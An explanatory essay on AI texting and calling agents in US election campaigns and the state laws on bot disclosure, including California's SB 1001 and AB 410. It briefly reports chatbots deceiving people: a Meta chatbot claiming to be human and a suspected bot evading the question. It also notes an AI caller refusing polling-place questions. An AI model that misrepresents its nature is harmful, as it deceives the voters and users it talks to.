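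The call would also still have used Biden's voice, without his consent, against people who were campaigning for him. A different case makes it easier to judge whether this is a serious harm when nobody is deceived. A candidate for Congress might face an opponent who refuses to debate. The candidate could put an AI version of the opponent at the other lectern, give it a clone of the opponent's voice and a stock of their public statements, and remind the audience throughout that it is an AI.

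This is partly defensible, because the opponent could have come and the audience may learn more than it would from an empty chair. Politicians also have to put up with impressionists, and few people think impressionists need permission.

An impressionist usually exaggerates for a laugh, while the debating software is supposed to give the answers the opponent would give. If the moderator asks about a bill the opponent has never discussed, the software may invent a position. The audience can learn from the label that the opponent didn't say these words, but not whether she would agree with them. Some people may remember the answer and forget where it came from, and anyone can cut a clip that leaves out the label. The rival who set up the software also gains if it argues badly.

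AI Anno could make up a position too, but Anno had chosen to take that risk and had a team to correct the mistakes. The absent opponent has not agreed to the risk and has no such team. If she spends the next week denying things a machine said in her voice, she is giving her rival the debate she declined. The rival could avoid most of this by reading out the opponent's published statements, with their dates, and answering those.

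## AI texting agents in the 2026 US elections

Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election on 7 April 2026, more than a million voters received a text message inviting them to ask about Chris Taylor, one of the candidates. Anyone who replied got answers from a campaign agent that called itself a "virtual assistant". Unlike AI Anno or the Dean Machine, this agent didn't belong to the candidate it promoted.

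### The Wisconsin campaign

Defend Our Courts, an outside group aligned with the Democrats, ran the campaign with Convos, a company that sells AI texting agents. The group's co-founder, Joe Bachman, got the idea after seeing that most residents still didn't know whom to support less than two months before the vote, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). In polls, about two-thirds of registered voters were undecided in February, and about half still were in mid-March. The group therefore texted people it had identified as undecided.

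One message asked voters whether they had questions about Taylor's record "and why it matters", and said the assistant would be available until they voted. The organisers said they wanted to help people make an informed decision, but they also wanted Taylor to win. A voter who wanted to hear the case for her opponent, Maria Lazar, would have had to look elsewhere. That is also true of volunteers who campaign door to door, who aren't expected to argue for both sides.

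Taylor's campaign told Wisconsin Public Radio that it "can't control the activity of outside groups in this race" and that voters should examine the candidates independently. If the agent had misstated Taylor's views, her campaign might never have found out and could not have corrected the software.

Tom Carroll, the chief executive of Convos, proposed a standard for such cases in Campaigns & Elections' *Campaigns Need AI Guardrails Before the 2026 Midterms*: "If AI answers a voter, the campaign owns that answer." This works well for a candidate like Anno, who can lose votes over his avatar's mistakes. Defend Our Courts, which was responsible for the answers in Wisconsin, had no votes to lose because it wasn't on the ballot.

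### How a texting agent works

Vendors describe much the same procedure:

1. The client supplies the material. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* lists candidate biographies, platforms, policies and event details. For the Wisconsin race, Convos used Taylor's voting history, her policy positions and election details that voters asked about, according to Deseret News.
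2. A person writes the first text. Convos advises clients to keep it to a sentence, an introduction and a question.
3. If the voter replies, the AI takes over. Carroll says it answers within 30 seconds, in any language.
4. The agent passes some conversations to a human. Carroll recommends this for sensitive or unexpected questions.
5. The software records the conversation and reports to the client on what voters said.

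Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist who trains campaigns to use AI, told Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, that a human writes and sends the first message in almost all cases. The voter therefore decides whether to reply based on a human's words, and the machine starts writing only after the voter replies. A disclosure in the machine's first answer comes too late for someone who would not have replied to a bot.

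Carroll told Wisconsin Public Radio that Convos relies solely on the client's data, unlike ChatGPT and Gemini, which use language models to create new content. Gaitana's founders made a similar distinction. Both distinctions are weak because software that can answer an unforeseen question in any language almost certainly uses a language model, which can misstate a correct source.

The fifth step may be as useful to a campaign as the answers. *The Impact*, a newsletter from the Democratic consulting firm MFStrategies, says that Convos tags every reply for sentiment, topic and level of support. The firm was promoting the software, then called PubSent. Subtext, the texting company that helped launch the rival product IONCandidate in June 2026, says that IONCandidate adds every exchange to the campaign's file on that voter. The campaign then uses these conversations to decide whom to target.

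A voter who mentions her medical bills while asking about health policy may be giving the campaign information that it will use to ask her for money. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the texting firm Vector Political, describes this as "listening at a scale that campaigns have never listened at before". Anno's party published its AI interviews, but American campaigns have little reason to publish what voters tell them, because their opponents could read it.

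### How many people reply

Defend Our Courts reported that 1.1 million people received texts and just over 10,000 of them, about 0.9 percent, responded.

Vector's figures are harder to interpret. Santalucia told Javaid that the firm had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or 0.8 to 1.2 conversations per hundred texts. But the firm also claims that 5 to 10 percent of people respond. If each text had gone to a different person, that response rate would mean at least 125,000 replies.

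Both claims could be true if Vector texted the same people repeatedly. At five texts each, 2.5 million texts would reach 500,000 people, and 25,000 conversations would be a 5 percent response rate. Both could also be true if most replies were requests to stop and Vector counted those as responses but not as conversations.

Opt-outs may account for a large share of the responses Subtext reports for one campaign. The company says that nearly 71,000 texts had a 2 percent response rate, or about 1,400 replies. It also says that nearly 14 percent of those who "engaged" became donors, producing 115 contributions. If each donor gave once, about 820 people engaged. The other 600 or so replies may have been opt-outs, which would fit the reported opt-out rate of less than 1 percent.

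| Firm or product | Texts | Replies or conversations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convos, in Wisconsin | 1.1 million recipients | just over 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Vector Political | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| IONCandidate, one campaign | nearly 71,000 texts | about 1,400 | 2% |

All of these figures come from the firms or their clients, who have an interest in making them look good, yet they are still modest. Subtext advertises a peak response rate of 4.77 percent as nearly five times the industry standard, which puts the standard at about 1 percent. By that measure, the Wisconsin texts did about as well as ordinary political texts. This makes sense, because recipients don't interact with the agent until they reply.

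Vector says that 10 to 20 percent of people who reply exchange ten or more texts with its agent, and that a few have talked to it for hours.

### How many votes could have moved

Taylor won by 305,234 votes, 905,490 to 600,256. If one in ten of the 10,000 people who replied switched from Lazar to Taylor because of the conversation, those 1,000 switches would have added 2,000 votes to the lead, or less than 1 percent of it, since each takes a vote from Lazar and gives one to Taylor. The one-in-ten rate is only an assumption, and the experiments on chatbot persuasion discussed later give a better basis for guessing. Even if all 10,000 had switched, the agent would account for less than 7 percent of the lead.

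The texts could also have affected people who read them and didn't answer. Urban Milwaukee's *State Voters Slammed with Mostly Republican Political Texts* cites a 2018 study by Tech for Campaigns, a group that helps Democrats with digital marketing. The study found that people who received a text were one percent more likely to vote. On a generous reading, that is one extra voter per hundred recipients, or 11,000 more voters in Wisconsin. Even if they had all chosen Taylor, they would make up less than 4 percent of her lead. AI would also have contributed little to any such effect, because a person wrote the message.

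Lazar would have won if about 153,000 of Taylor's voters had switched sides, or one for every seven people the group texted. Taylor had other advantages, such as raising five times as much money as Lazar, according to FOX6 News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court* (2026).

In a closer race, an agent like this could change the result. Two thousand votes was about 0.13 percent of the total in Wisconsin, and candidates occasionally win by less than that.

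### Ashley and the "virtual assistant"

Campaigns used AI agents for phone calls before AI texting agents became common. In December 2023, Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, began using an AI caller named Ashley, made by a company called Civox. Ashley made thousands of calls to likely primary voters, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Pa. congressional candidate became the first in the world* (2023). It generated its answers during the call and could speak more than 20 languages.

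The calls opened with "Hello. My name is Ashley, and I'm an artificial intelligence volunteer", PoliticsPA reported. Civox also gave Ashley a slightly metallic voice to remind people that they were talking to a machine. The law required neither the introduction nor the voice, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Meet Ashley, the world's first AI-powered political campaign caller* (2023). Atoll Times' *Meet Ashley, the world's first AI-powered political campaign caller* (2023) quotes one person who took a call and liked that Ashley "didn't try to fool me".

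According to iNFOnews, Daniels's spokesperson said that some people had thorough conversations but many gave one-word answers, as they might to a bank's automated line.

Two months after Ashley's launch, the FCC ruled that calls with AI voices generally need consent. The ruling doesn't cover text messages, which may be one reason campaign agents have moved to texting. Other rules on automated texts still apply.

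The Wisconsin agent's introduction was less clear than Ashley's. Many people would take "virtual assistant" to mean a bot, but it is also a job title for people who do office work remotely. A voter could also easily assume that the assistant worked for Taylor. Stefanie Party, a Cleveland resident who gets up to five political texts a day, told Javaid that even if an AI claimed to offer good information, she would have "no idea who's on the other side of that".

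Convos encourages clients to disclose the AI in the first text but doesn't require it, although some states do. Its co-founder Andrew Missey told Campaigns & Elections that some people are more willing to reply, and have longer conversations, when they know they are texting with an AI, but he called this evidence anecdotal. If he is right, campaigns have little to lose by disclosing the AI as plainly as Ashley did.

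### The case for texting agents

Campaigns already send huge numbers of texts, and many are bad at handling the replies. Carroll (2026) points out in *Campaign texting now routine; managing responses is not* that a single mailing can bring in hundreds or thousands of replies within a short time. Some voters ask where to vote, others want to argue, and many want the texts to stop but don't use the word "STOP". Staff may miss these requests, or the campaign may honour them on one number and keep texting from another. An AI agent that recognises opt-out requests in ordinary language, such as "please leave me alone", would help even voters who never want to talk to it.

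AI texting can also help people whom campaigns tend to neglect. A voter who reads only Hmong may find no volunteer who can answer her, and someone who works nights may have questions at three in the morning. In a judicial race where few people know anything about the candidates, a quick answer from a partisan source may be better than none.

Carroll told Wisconsin Public Radio that Convos lets organisers work at a scale that "just has not been possible", but the Wisconsin figures don't quite support this. Ten thousand conversations in just under three weeks is about 500 a day. If a volunteer can handle 40 in a shift, about a dozen volunteers a day could have managed them, although they would have struggled to reply within 30 seconds when many people wrote at once. The agent saved a good deal of labour, but a well-organised campaign could have had most of these conversations without it.

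### What rival texting firms object to

Some of the strongest criticism comes from companies that sell older kinds of political texting. They have a commercial reason to dislike the new firms, but they also understand the industry.

Josh Justice runs Peerly, a platform for peer-to-peer texting, in which people send the messages and handle the replies. He told Javaid that he doesn't think it is ethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters. A disclaimer would make it "a lot better", he said, but would defeat the original purpose of putting voters in touch with other people. He doesn't object to AI that analyses data or guides volunteers.

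A disclaimer deals with the deception, since a voter who knows she is texting with a bot hasn't mistaken it for a neighbour. But Justice also questions what the conversation is worth, because a volunteer's willingness to spend an evening texting strangers is some evidence that people care about the candidate, while an agent's enthusiastic texts show only that someone paid for them.

Nathan Rifkin, co-chief executive of Scale to Win, which works for progressive campaigns, worries that the agents may give false information and that users can lead them into saying "some pretty horrific things". He thinks this is worse when the software speaks as the candidate. IONCandidate is designed to reply "in the candidate's voice", which means in the candidate's style, not with a voice clone.

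Limiting an agent to approved material reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Suppose a Wisconsin voter had asked how Taylor would rule on a challenge to the state's abortion laws. Judicial candidates are not supposed to promise how they will decide cases, but the agent had Taylor's voting history from her time as a Democratic state legislator. Even if it got every fact right, it could have inferred a ruling from those votes and told the voter something Taylor herself could not properly have said.

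Carroll worries most about practical mistakes. He argues that a wrong answer about where to vote or what identification to bring is harder to detect than a fake advertisement and more likely to stop someone from voting. Ashley's makers avoided this problem. When Politico tested Ashley for *A Democratic campaign deploys the first synthetic AI caller*, it would not say where to vote and offered to connect the caller to a human. This is safe but doesn't much help someone looking for a polling station. A link to the official polling-place lookup would be better than a refusal or an improvised answer.

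### The midterm campaigns

By July 2026, Convos had worked with roughly 50 campaigns that year, about half its target and up from 10 in 2025. Most clients of such firms prefer not to say publicly that they use them. Santalucia told Javaid that some clients want to protect their "secret sauce" and that nobody knows yet what the public will think.

Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used AI chatbots to text voters despite being "personally pretty against AI". According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), he had also drafted a proposal to block data centres that local people don't want. He called using the chatbots probably the most complicated decision of his campaign, and hoped it would help people feel "seen and listened to". Voters' messages to the chatbots could reach him only if somebody on the campaign read them.

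Republicans have adopted AI faster than Democrats, according to experts Javaid interviewed. Wilson thinks this is because Democrats worry more about AI's effects on the environment and jobs. But the best-documented texting campaigns were Democratic, and the more visible Republican examples did not involve texting. In Georgia, Clark Dean had a chatbot on his website. In the Texas Senate race, Ken Paxton released an AI-generated video of his Republican rival John Cornyn dancing with a Democrat, with a disclosure in small print. Cornyn answered with an AI-generated video of Paxton that had no disclosure, Deseret News reports.

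A month after the November elections, the only published results for texting agents still seem to come from the vendors. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* had warned that the most important uses of AI in the midterms might not become known until 2027 or later.

A campaign could measure part of the effect quite cheaply. Defend Our Courts could have picked 100,000 of its 1.1 million voters at random and sent them no texts. States record who voted, though not for whom, so Defend Our Courts could then have compared turnout among the voters it texted and those it didn't. To separate the agent's effect from that of the first message, it would have needed a third group of voters who received the same first message but got their answers from a human. It would also have needed a survey to find out whether anyone changed their mind about Taylor.

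## California's bot disclosure law and the state laws that followed

California passed the first American law against bots that hide what they are in order to influence votes. The governor signed SB 1001 on 28 September 2018, and it took effect on 1 July 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT came out. Legislators had automated social media accounts in mind. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018), an analysis of an early draft, cites Oxford researchers who found that highly automated accounts produced nearly 18 percent of Twitter traffic about the 2016 presidential election. These bots could post rants and confuse a discussion but couldn't answer a voter's questions about a judge's record.

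SB 1001 requires much less than news reports now imply when they list California among the states where a campaign agent must identify itself.

### What SB 1001 prohibits

Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), the enacted text, a person breaks the law only by doing all of the following:

1. Using a bot, meaning an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person".
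2. Using it to communicate with someone in California online. "Online" means on a website or app that is "public-facing", and social networks and publications count.
3. Intending to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity.
4. Doing so in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication.
5. Deceiving them in order to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

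Anyone who discloses that the bot is a bot escapes liability. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot talks to, but the law doesn't prescribe its wording or timing. Disclosure is a defence, not a general duty, so a campaign that never meant to mislead anyone doesn't need it. National Law Review's *When AI Feels Human* (2026) makes the common mistake of saying that any bot communicating with a Californian must disclose itself.

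Deception about content is probably the hardest condition to prove. Suppose a bot poses as a retired teacher called Carol and urges neighbours to vote for a school bond. If its messages describe roof leaks that Carol saw in her old classroom, a prosecutor can point to a false statement. If they only give the correct cost of the bond and ask for a yes vote, the bot has deceived people about who is speaking, but arguably not about the content of the messages.

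The definition of a bot is also carelessly drafted. "Person" in SB 1001 includes companies and other legal entities, so a lawyer could argue that a bot's posts are the result of a person, namely whoever runs it. A court would almost certainly reject this argument, because somebody runs every bot and the law would then cover none of them.

The early draft was broader, covering any misleading bot that hid its nature, whatever its purpose, and any software that could pass for a human, with or without an account. Platforms with at least 50 million monthly American users would have had to let people report bots, investigate within 72 hours and send regular reports to the attorney general. Legislators removed all of these duties. The enacted law still defines a large "online platform", with the threshold lowered to 10 million users, but uses the term only to exempt service providers from any duty.

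### Penalties and enforcement

SB 1001 sets no penalty of its own. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, private individuals can't sue under it, and the attorney general may seek up to $2,500 per violation. Prosecutors would have to rely on California's general laws against unfair competition and false advertising, which are poorly suited to elections. The Senate committee's 2018 description says the false advertising law concerns people who sell property or services, and the unfair competition law covers business acts and practices. A campaign that asks for votes isn't obviously selling anything or engaging in business. A vendor like Convos might be easier to pursue than the candidate who hires it.

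Voters could do even less, because a private person can sue under the unfair competition law only after losing money or property, and someone fooled by a bot before an election has usually lost neither.

Nobody seems to have enforced SB 1001 in the seven years since it took effect. Campaigns may be complying, or prosecutors may be unable to prove intent or find out who runs the bots. Without cases, courts haven't ruled on what "online" or "content" means.

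### How the law applies to four kinds of bot

SB 1001 applies most clearly to fake human accounts on social networks. An account's owner meets every condition if software runs the account under the name and photograph of a woman who doesn't exist and posts invented quotations from a candidate to turn voters against him. The law doesn't apply if a paid worker runs twenty such accounts by hand, because a person wrote the posts.

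AI Steve's web chat would probably have been legal in California without further disclosure, because a campaign that calls its chatbot AI Steve is very unlikely to be trying to pass it off as human. The chat was on a public website, but it isn't certain that a chat window counts as an "account". Endacott would have come closer to breaking the law if he had called the chatbot Steve and had it tell voters that it had been canvassing door to door.

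The law may not cover a texting agent, because it applies to bots used "online", which it defines as on a public-facing website or application. "Public-facing" suggests something that the public can visit or see, and a text message arrives in a private inbox. A campaign's lawyer would argue that a conversation between two phone numbers doesn't appear on any public-facing website or application. A prosecutor could reply that anyone can install a messaging app, so the app is public-facing even if the messages in it are not. The campaign seems to have the better argument about ordinary text messages, which travel over the phone network and don't need the internet. The prosecutor would have a stronger argument against a bot with a profile on a social network's messaging service.

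Even if text messages count as online, the law's other conditions still apply. The agent in Wisconsin called itself a "virtual assistant", which is vague but not a claim to be human, and its client wanted it to give accurate information about Chris Taylor. It would have been very hard to show that Defend Our Courts used that phrase to deceive people about the content of the messages.

SB 1001 almost certainly doesn't cover robocalls, because a phone call doesn't appear on a website or application and an autodialler isn't an online account. The law wouldn't have applied to Kramer's fake Biden call, even though the call was deceptive and meant to influence a vote.

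California has a separate rule for such calls, described in *AB 410* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Before an automatic device plays a recording, a live human voice must introduce the call, ask whether the listener consents to hear the message, and say whether the message uses an artificial voice. This is much stricter than SB 1001. The rule refers to a "prerecorded message", so it may not cover an agent like Ashley, which makes up its sentences during the call. The federal consent requirement for AI voices applies either way.

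### A text from Emma

*My First Encounter With a Political Spambot*, by the Californian software engineer Tom Bedor, illustrates the many ways to avoid SB 1001. Bedor describes a text from "Emma", an apparent bot, who wanted to talk about Israel. She said she was from a group called Friends for Peace but linked to a website with another name. A notice on that site disclosed that a company called Clock Tower X distributed the material on behalf of the State of Israel.

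Bedor tested Emma by telling her he loved her, then by pretending to be a confused grandparent. Her repetitive, credulous replies convinced him that a language model was writing them, though he couldn't prove it. When he asked directly whether she was one, she didn't answer.

Even if Emma was a bot, she probably didn't break SB 1001. She contacted Bedor by text, she wasn't selling anything, and she didn't ask him to vote for anyone. She also avoided the question instead of lying. Her replies sometimes took hours, which made Bedor suspect that a person was sending each one by hand, since federal law is more lenient about such texts. If so, it is debatable whether the account was automated.

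### How AB 410 would have changed the law

In February 2025 Assembly Member Lori Wilson introduced a bill to close most of these gaps. Under California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), anyone who used a bot to "autonomously communicate" with another person would have had to ensure that the bot did three things:

- disclosed, when it first communicated with the person, that it was a bot and not a human being
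- truthfully answered any later question about whether it was a bot
- didn't try to mislead the person about this.

The same duties would have applied whatever the purpose of the conversation, whether the bot sold shoes, offered therapy or canvassed for a candidate. Nobody would have had to prove what the user intended. The attorney general and local prosecutors could have sought a court order and $1,000 per violation.

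The bill also changed the definition of a bot. It included an "application" as well as an account, which would have helped cover chat windows and probably texting agents. It replaced "person" with "human being", so nobody could argue that a company had written the posts. It covered only bots that a reasonable person could believe were human, which excluded cartoon characters in video games.

The duty to answer truthfully is useful even after a disclosure in the first message, because people forget or miss such statements and the software may contradict them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025) quotes an account of a test by the magazine WIRED, which asked a Meta chatbot modelled on a celebrity chef whether it was an AI. The chatbot replied, "I'm the real deal, baby!", although Meta had labelled the messages as AI-generated in a notice below the character's picture.

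AB 410 also had a gap, because Wilson agreed in committee to limit it to bots that operate autonomously, which exempted those with some form of human oversight. The committee compared this to a California rule that requires no disclaimer on AI-written messages to patients if a licensed health worker has read or reviewed them. But a nurse who checks a message about medication helps the patient, while a volunteer who presses "send" five hundred times an evening may not read the messages at all. The bill didn't define "autonomously", so Emma's operators could have argued that it didn't apply to them.

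A rule requiring bots to identify themselves in their first message would also be less effective for texting than for other kinds of chat, because a human usually writes the opening text and the bot "first communicates" only after the voter replies.

AB 410 had little visible opposition. Oakland Privacy, a local advocacy group, worried that an early definition might imply that bots were persons, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, raised free-speech concerns. The Assembly passed the bill 77 to 2, Microsoft supported it, and no opponent wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee in time for its July hearing. On 29 August 2025, a committee shelved the bill by holding it "under submission". There is no sign that it moved again before the two-year session ended.

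### What other states require

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills specifically about chatbots in 2026. But most of the relevant laws cover either how political content looks and sounds or what chatbots do in business, so most don't cover a campaign's texting agent.

| Law or bill | What it covers | Status | A campaign's texting agent |
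|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1001 | Bots that deceive people to sell something or influence a vote | In force since 2019 | Doubtful |
| North Dakota HB 1167 | Political content that uses AI to look or sound like a human | Enacted in 2025 | Not if it sends only text |
| New Jersey A4729 | Chatbots that give information on elections or candidates | In committee | Covered |
| Maine's chatbot law | Chatbots in trade and commerce | Enacted in 2025 | Probably not covered |
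| Utah's AI disclosure law | Generative AI in consumer transactions and licensed occupations | In force since 2024 | Probably not covered |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots | In force since January 2026 | Almost certainly not covered |

The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1167* (2025), which passed with no votes against, applies to political content that people create with AI "to visually or audibly impersonate a human". Such content must prominently carry the words "THIS CONTENT GENERATED BY ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE." The law requires a label on the content rather than disclosure by a bot, and it exempts content that uses AI only to generate text.

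Because the law makes no exception for consent, "impersonate" covers even a candidate who puts out a message in a clone of her own voice, and she would need the label. It is less clear whether Ashley's calls would have needed it. If "a human" means a particular person, they wouldn't have, because she wasn't impersonating anyone. But if any humanlike voice counts, they would have, even though she introduced herself as artificial.

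New Jersey's proposed A4729 is the only one of these measures that clearly covers campaign agents. It would apply to chatbots that use generative AI to inform voters about an election, or about a candidate's accomplishments, policy positions or qualifications, according to National Law Review's *Proposed New Jersey Legislation Signals Expanding AI Compliance Obligations* (2026). A disclosure that the voter can see or hear would have to come before the content. The bill would cover text as well as speech and would not require proof of intent. It could also apply to a general-purpose chatbot that someone asks about polling hours.

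The penalties would be $6,000 for the first offence and $12,000 for each later one. The agent in Wisconsin held about 10,000 conversations. If every conversation counted separately, a campaign that held that many without disclosure would owe nearly $120 million. A court probably wouldn't impose that much, but the threat might persuade a campaign to add a disclosure to its texts.

A4729 would still leave gaps. It defines generative AI as working with "limited or no human oversight", so a campaign could again argue that its system isn't covered because a volunteer presses "send". The bill might also miss an agent that only asks voters what worries them and records the answers, since the agent might not be giving them any information, even though that record may be what the campaign most wants. These gaps are hypothetical for now. LegiList's *A 4729* (2026) shows the bill going to the Assembly's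 appropriations committee on 11 May 2026 and lists no later action.

Maine and Utah regulate chatbots to protect consumers. Maine's 2025 law bars businesses from using a chatbot in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless they clearly disclose that it isn't. Like AB 410, it applies regardless of intent. Utah's law, which legislators narrowed in 2025, requires a business to disclose that it is using generative AI when a customer clearly asks. People in licensed occupations such as medicine must disclose it in high-risk conversations even if nobody asks. A Utah business using Emma to sell a product would have had to answer Bedor's question. Neither law is likely to help voters, because a campaign that asks for votes isn't selling anything, though it may be less clear whether the laws cover a bot that asks for donations.

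### Companion chatbots

The newest disclosure laws cover companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. California's SB 243 and a New York law were among the first, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Under SB 243, the operator must clearly disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking it is human.

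SB 243 is also easier to enforce than SB 1001. According to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), people injured by an operator's violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) calls it the first AI chatbot law that expressly lets individuals sue, since only the authorities could enforce the state laws already in effect.

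A campaign agent could share some features of a companion chatbot, which California's *SB 243* defines partly by its humanlike answers and its ability to meet "a user's social needs". Vector Political says that a few voters have talked to its agent for hours. But a court would be unlikely to treat a tool for discussing tax policy as a companion, and a voter would have to show that the missing disclosure had injured her. Californians therefore have stronger rights against a companion chatbot that fails to disclose that it is a bot than against a campaign agent that does the same. This difference is defensible because companion chatbots can harm vulnerable people more directly, but it leaves campaign agents almost unregulated.

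Some legislators now want to go beyond disclosure. New Jersey's A5607, introduced in October 2026, would treat chatbots as consumer products and could make providers liable for injuries even if they had taken all reasonable care, according to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026). Liability might help a voter whom a chatbot sent to the wrong polling place more than a disclosure would, but she would have to persuade a court that a lost vote is an injury.

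### The first-message rule

Neither North Dakota's nor California's law requires campaigns to tell people in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant, though Javaid wrote in a 2026 report for NPR that campaigns in both states must do so.

Neither North Dakota's law nor California's SB 1001 mentions a first message. North Dakota's law exempts pure text, so a texting agent there would need the label only if it also sent something like a synthetic picture or recording of a person. SB 1001 may not cover texts at all, and it applies only to people who intend to deceive. AB 410, a California bill that failed, did contain a first-message rule, and the report may have confused it with SB 1001.

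As practical advice for California, though, the claim is sound. Disclosure takes a few words and removes any liability under SB 1001, and if a campaign discloses in its opening text, voters can hardly complain that they learned too late.

### The free-speech objections

U.S. laws that force people to disclose something about their speech must satisfy the First Amendment, and courts protect political speech most strongly. Objections to bot disclosure laws concern anonymity and compelled speech.

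The leading case on anonymity is *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Ohio had fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for distributing leaflets against a school tax without her name on them, and the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment protected her. A bot disclosure law requires less than Ohio's law did, because "this account is automated" doesn't reveal who runs the account.

Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo accept that point in "Regulating Bot Speech" (2019), but argue that enforcement could still unmask people. If the authorities suspect an anonymous account is an undisclosed bot, its owner may have to reveal her identity to prove she is human. They also worry that private companies and other governments could use the same mechanisms for censorship, and that broad rules could stifle bots that entertain or criticise. The risk of unmasking was greatest in the early draft of SB 1001,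 which would have required platforms to investigate anyone users reported. The enacted law largely avoids this risk by exempting platforms, but as a result nobody has a duty to look for bots.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to AB 410 as compelled speech. It argued that requiring disclosure from all bots, instead of only malicious or deceptive ones, served no significant interest and violated the First Amendment. It pointed out that many chatbots deliver words that people wrote, and that people also code the more sophisticated ones.

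The Assembly committee began its reply by arguing that software has no free-speech rights. It cited the law professor Cass Sunstein, who writes that AI has no more of these rights than a toaster, but that restrictions on AI speech may still violate people's rights. It also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett suggested that when software makes more of the choices, its output may have a weaker connection to anyone's protected expression. By this reasoning, text that a language model improvises may not be anyone's speech, unlike a hand-written list of questions and answers, which is its writer's speech.

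This reply is weakest for campaign agents. The committee conceded that a bot could be so closely calibrated to a human's message that the human's rights are involved, and Convos and its rivals sell bots of that kind. Defend Our Courts gave its agent Taylor's record and positions so that it would make the case for Taylor to voters. If a printed leaflet making the same case is protected speech, it is hard to see why the agent's answers would lose all protection because software chose the wording.

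The committee's better argument was that AB 410 required little. It cited a federal appeals court's view that disclosure requirements are usually less burdensome than other restrictions on speech, and that courts judge them more leniently and routinely uphold them. Bots could discuss anything as long as they told people that they were bots. A campaign would lose only whatever advantage it got from voters' mistaken belief that a human was writing to them.

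AB 410's breadth may have made it legally safer in one respect. Courts are suspicious of laws that single out particular subjects, and AB 410 would have treated a bot that discussed an election the same as one that discussed any other subject. SB 1001 singles out sales and votes, but it can be defended as a law against deception. New Jersey's A4729 combines the features that are hardest to defend, since it singles out election information and applies to campaigns that deceive nobody. Its supporters would have to argue that elections are important and the burden is small.

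### The rulings on California's deepfake laws

California has already lost two cases over AI in elections. Christopher Kohls, a satirist who had parodied a Kamala Harris advertisement with an imitation of her voice, challenged two 2024 laws, AB 2839 and AB 2655. AB 2839 restricted materially deceptive AI content about candidates near elections, but satirists could avoid liability by labelling their content. AB 2655 required large platforms to deal with such content.

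On 29 August 2025, the day AB 410 stalled, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California (2025) permanently barred the state from enforcing AB 2839. Judge John Mendez found that the law "discriminates based on content, viewpoint, and speaker", as quoted in Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reports that he accepted that California has a compelling interest in honest elections, but did not accept that the law was the least restrictive way to protect that interest. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (2025), a privacy group, had filed a brief defending the law.

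The ruling is a warning to anyone drafting a bot disclosure law, but it doesn't settle whether such a law would survive in court. A large label on a parody ruins the joke by announcing it, whereas a texting agent that identifies itself as automated can still make the same argument for its candidate. Disclosure would do more damage to a bot that parodied a senator, and a court might well excuse that bot from the requirement.

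SB 1001's intent requirement also gives it some protection that AB 2839 lacked, because a satirist isn't trying to deceive anyone about the content. But the requirement makes the law very hard to enforce. Removing it, as Wilson tried to do, would make the law easier for prosecutors to use but give campaigns more reason to challenge it.

The same court blocked AB 2655 for a different reason, holding in its *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act overrides it. That 1996 federal law protects online services from most liability for what their users post. Legal Newsline reports that the court didn't rule on the First Amendment question. California appealed in September 2025, and the two sides were still filing briefs in March 2026, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln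 Law Institute. SB 1001 is much less vulnerable to a Section 230 challenge because it regulates the people who use bots and exempts the platforms.

Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) counted 29 state deepfake laws in effect in August 2026, with those of California and Hawaii permanently blocked. Minnesota and Texas ban political deepfakes for a period before elections, Maryland bans them all year, and the other states require disclosures in political advertisements. After losing in court, Hawaii passed a new law against using deepfakes of people in advertisements without their consent. The new law protects people whose face or voice is imitated, but not voters who text with a bot that uses a human name like Emma.

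### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Some members of Congress and the Trump administration want to stop states from regulating AI, or at least from each setting different rules. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it.

In December 2025, President Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs either a court ruling or an act of Congress. One plain sentence at the start of a conversation would satisfy nearly all of the laws and bills described here, so while companies that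 operate nationally have a fair complaint about conflicting rules, it is a weak argument against bot disclosure in particular.

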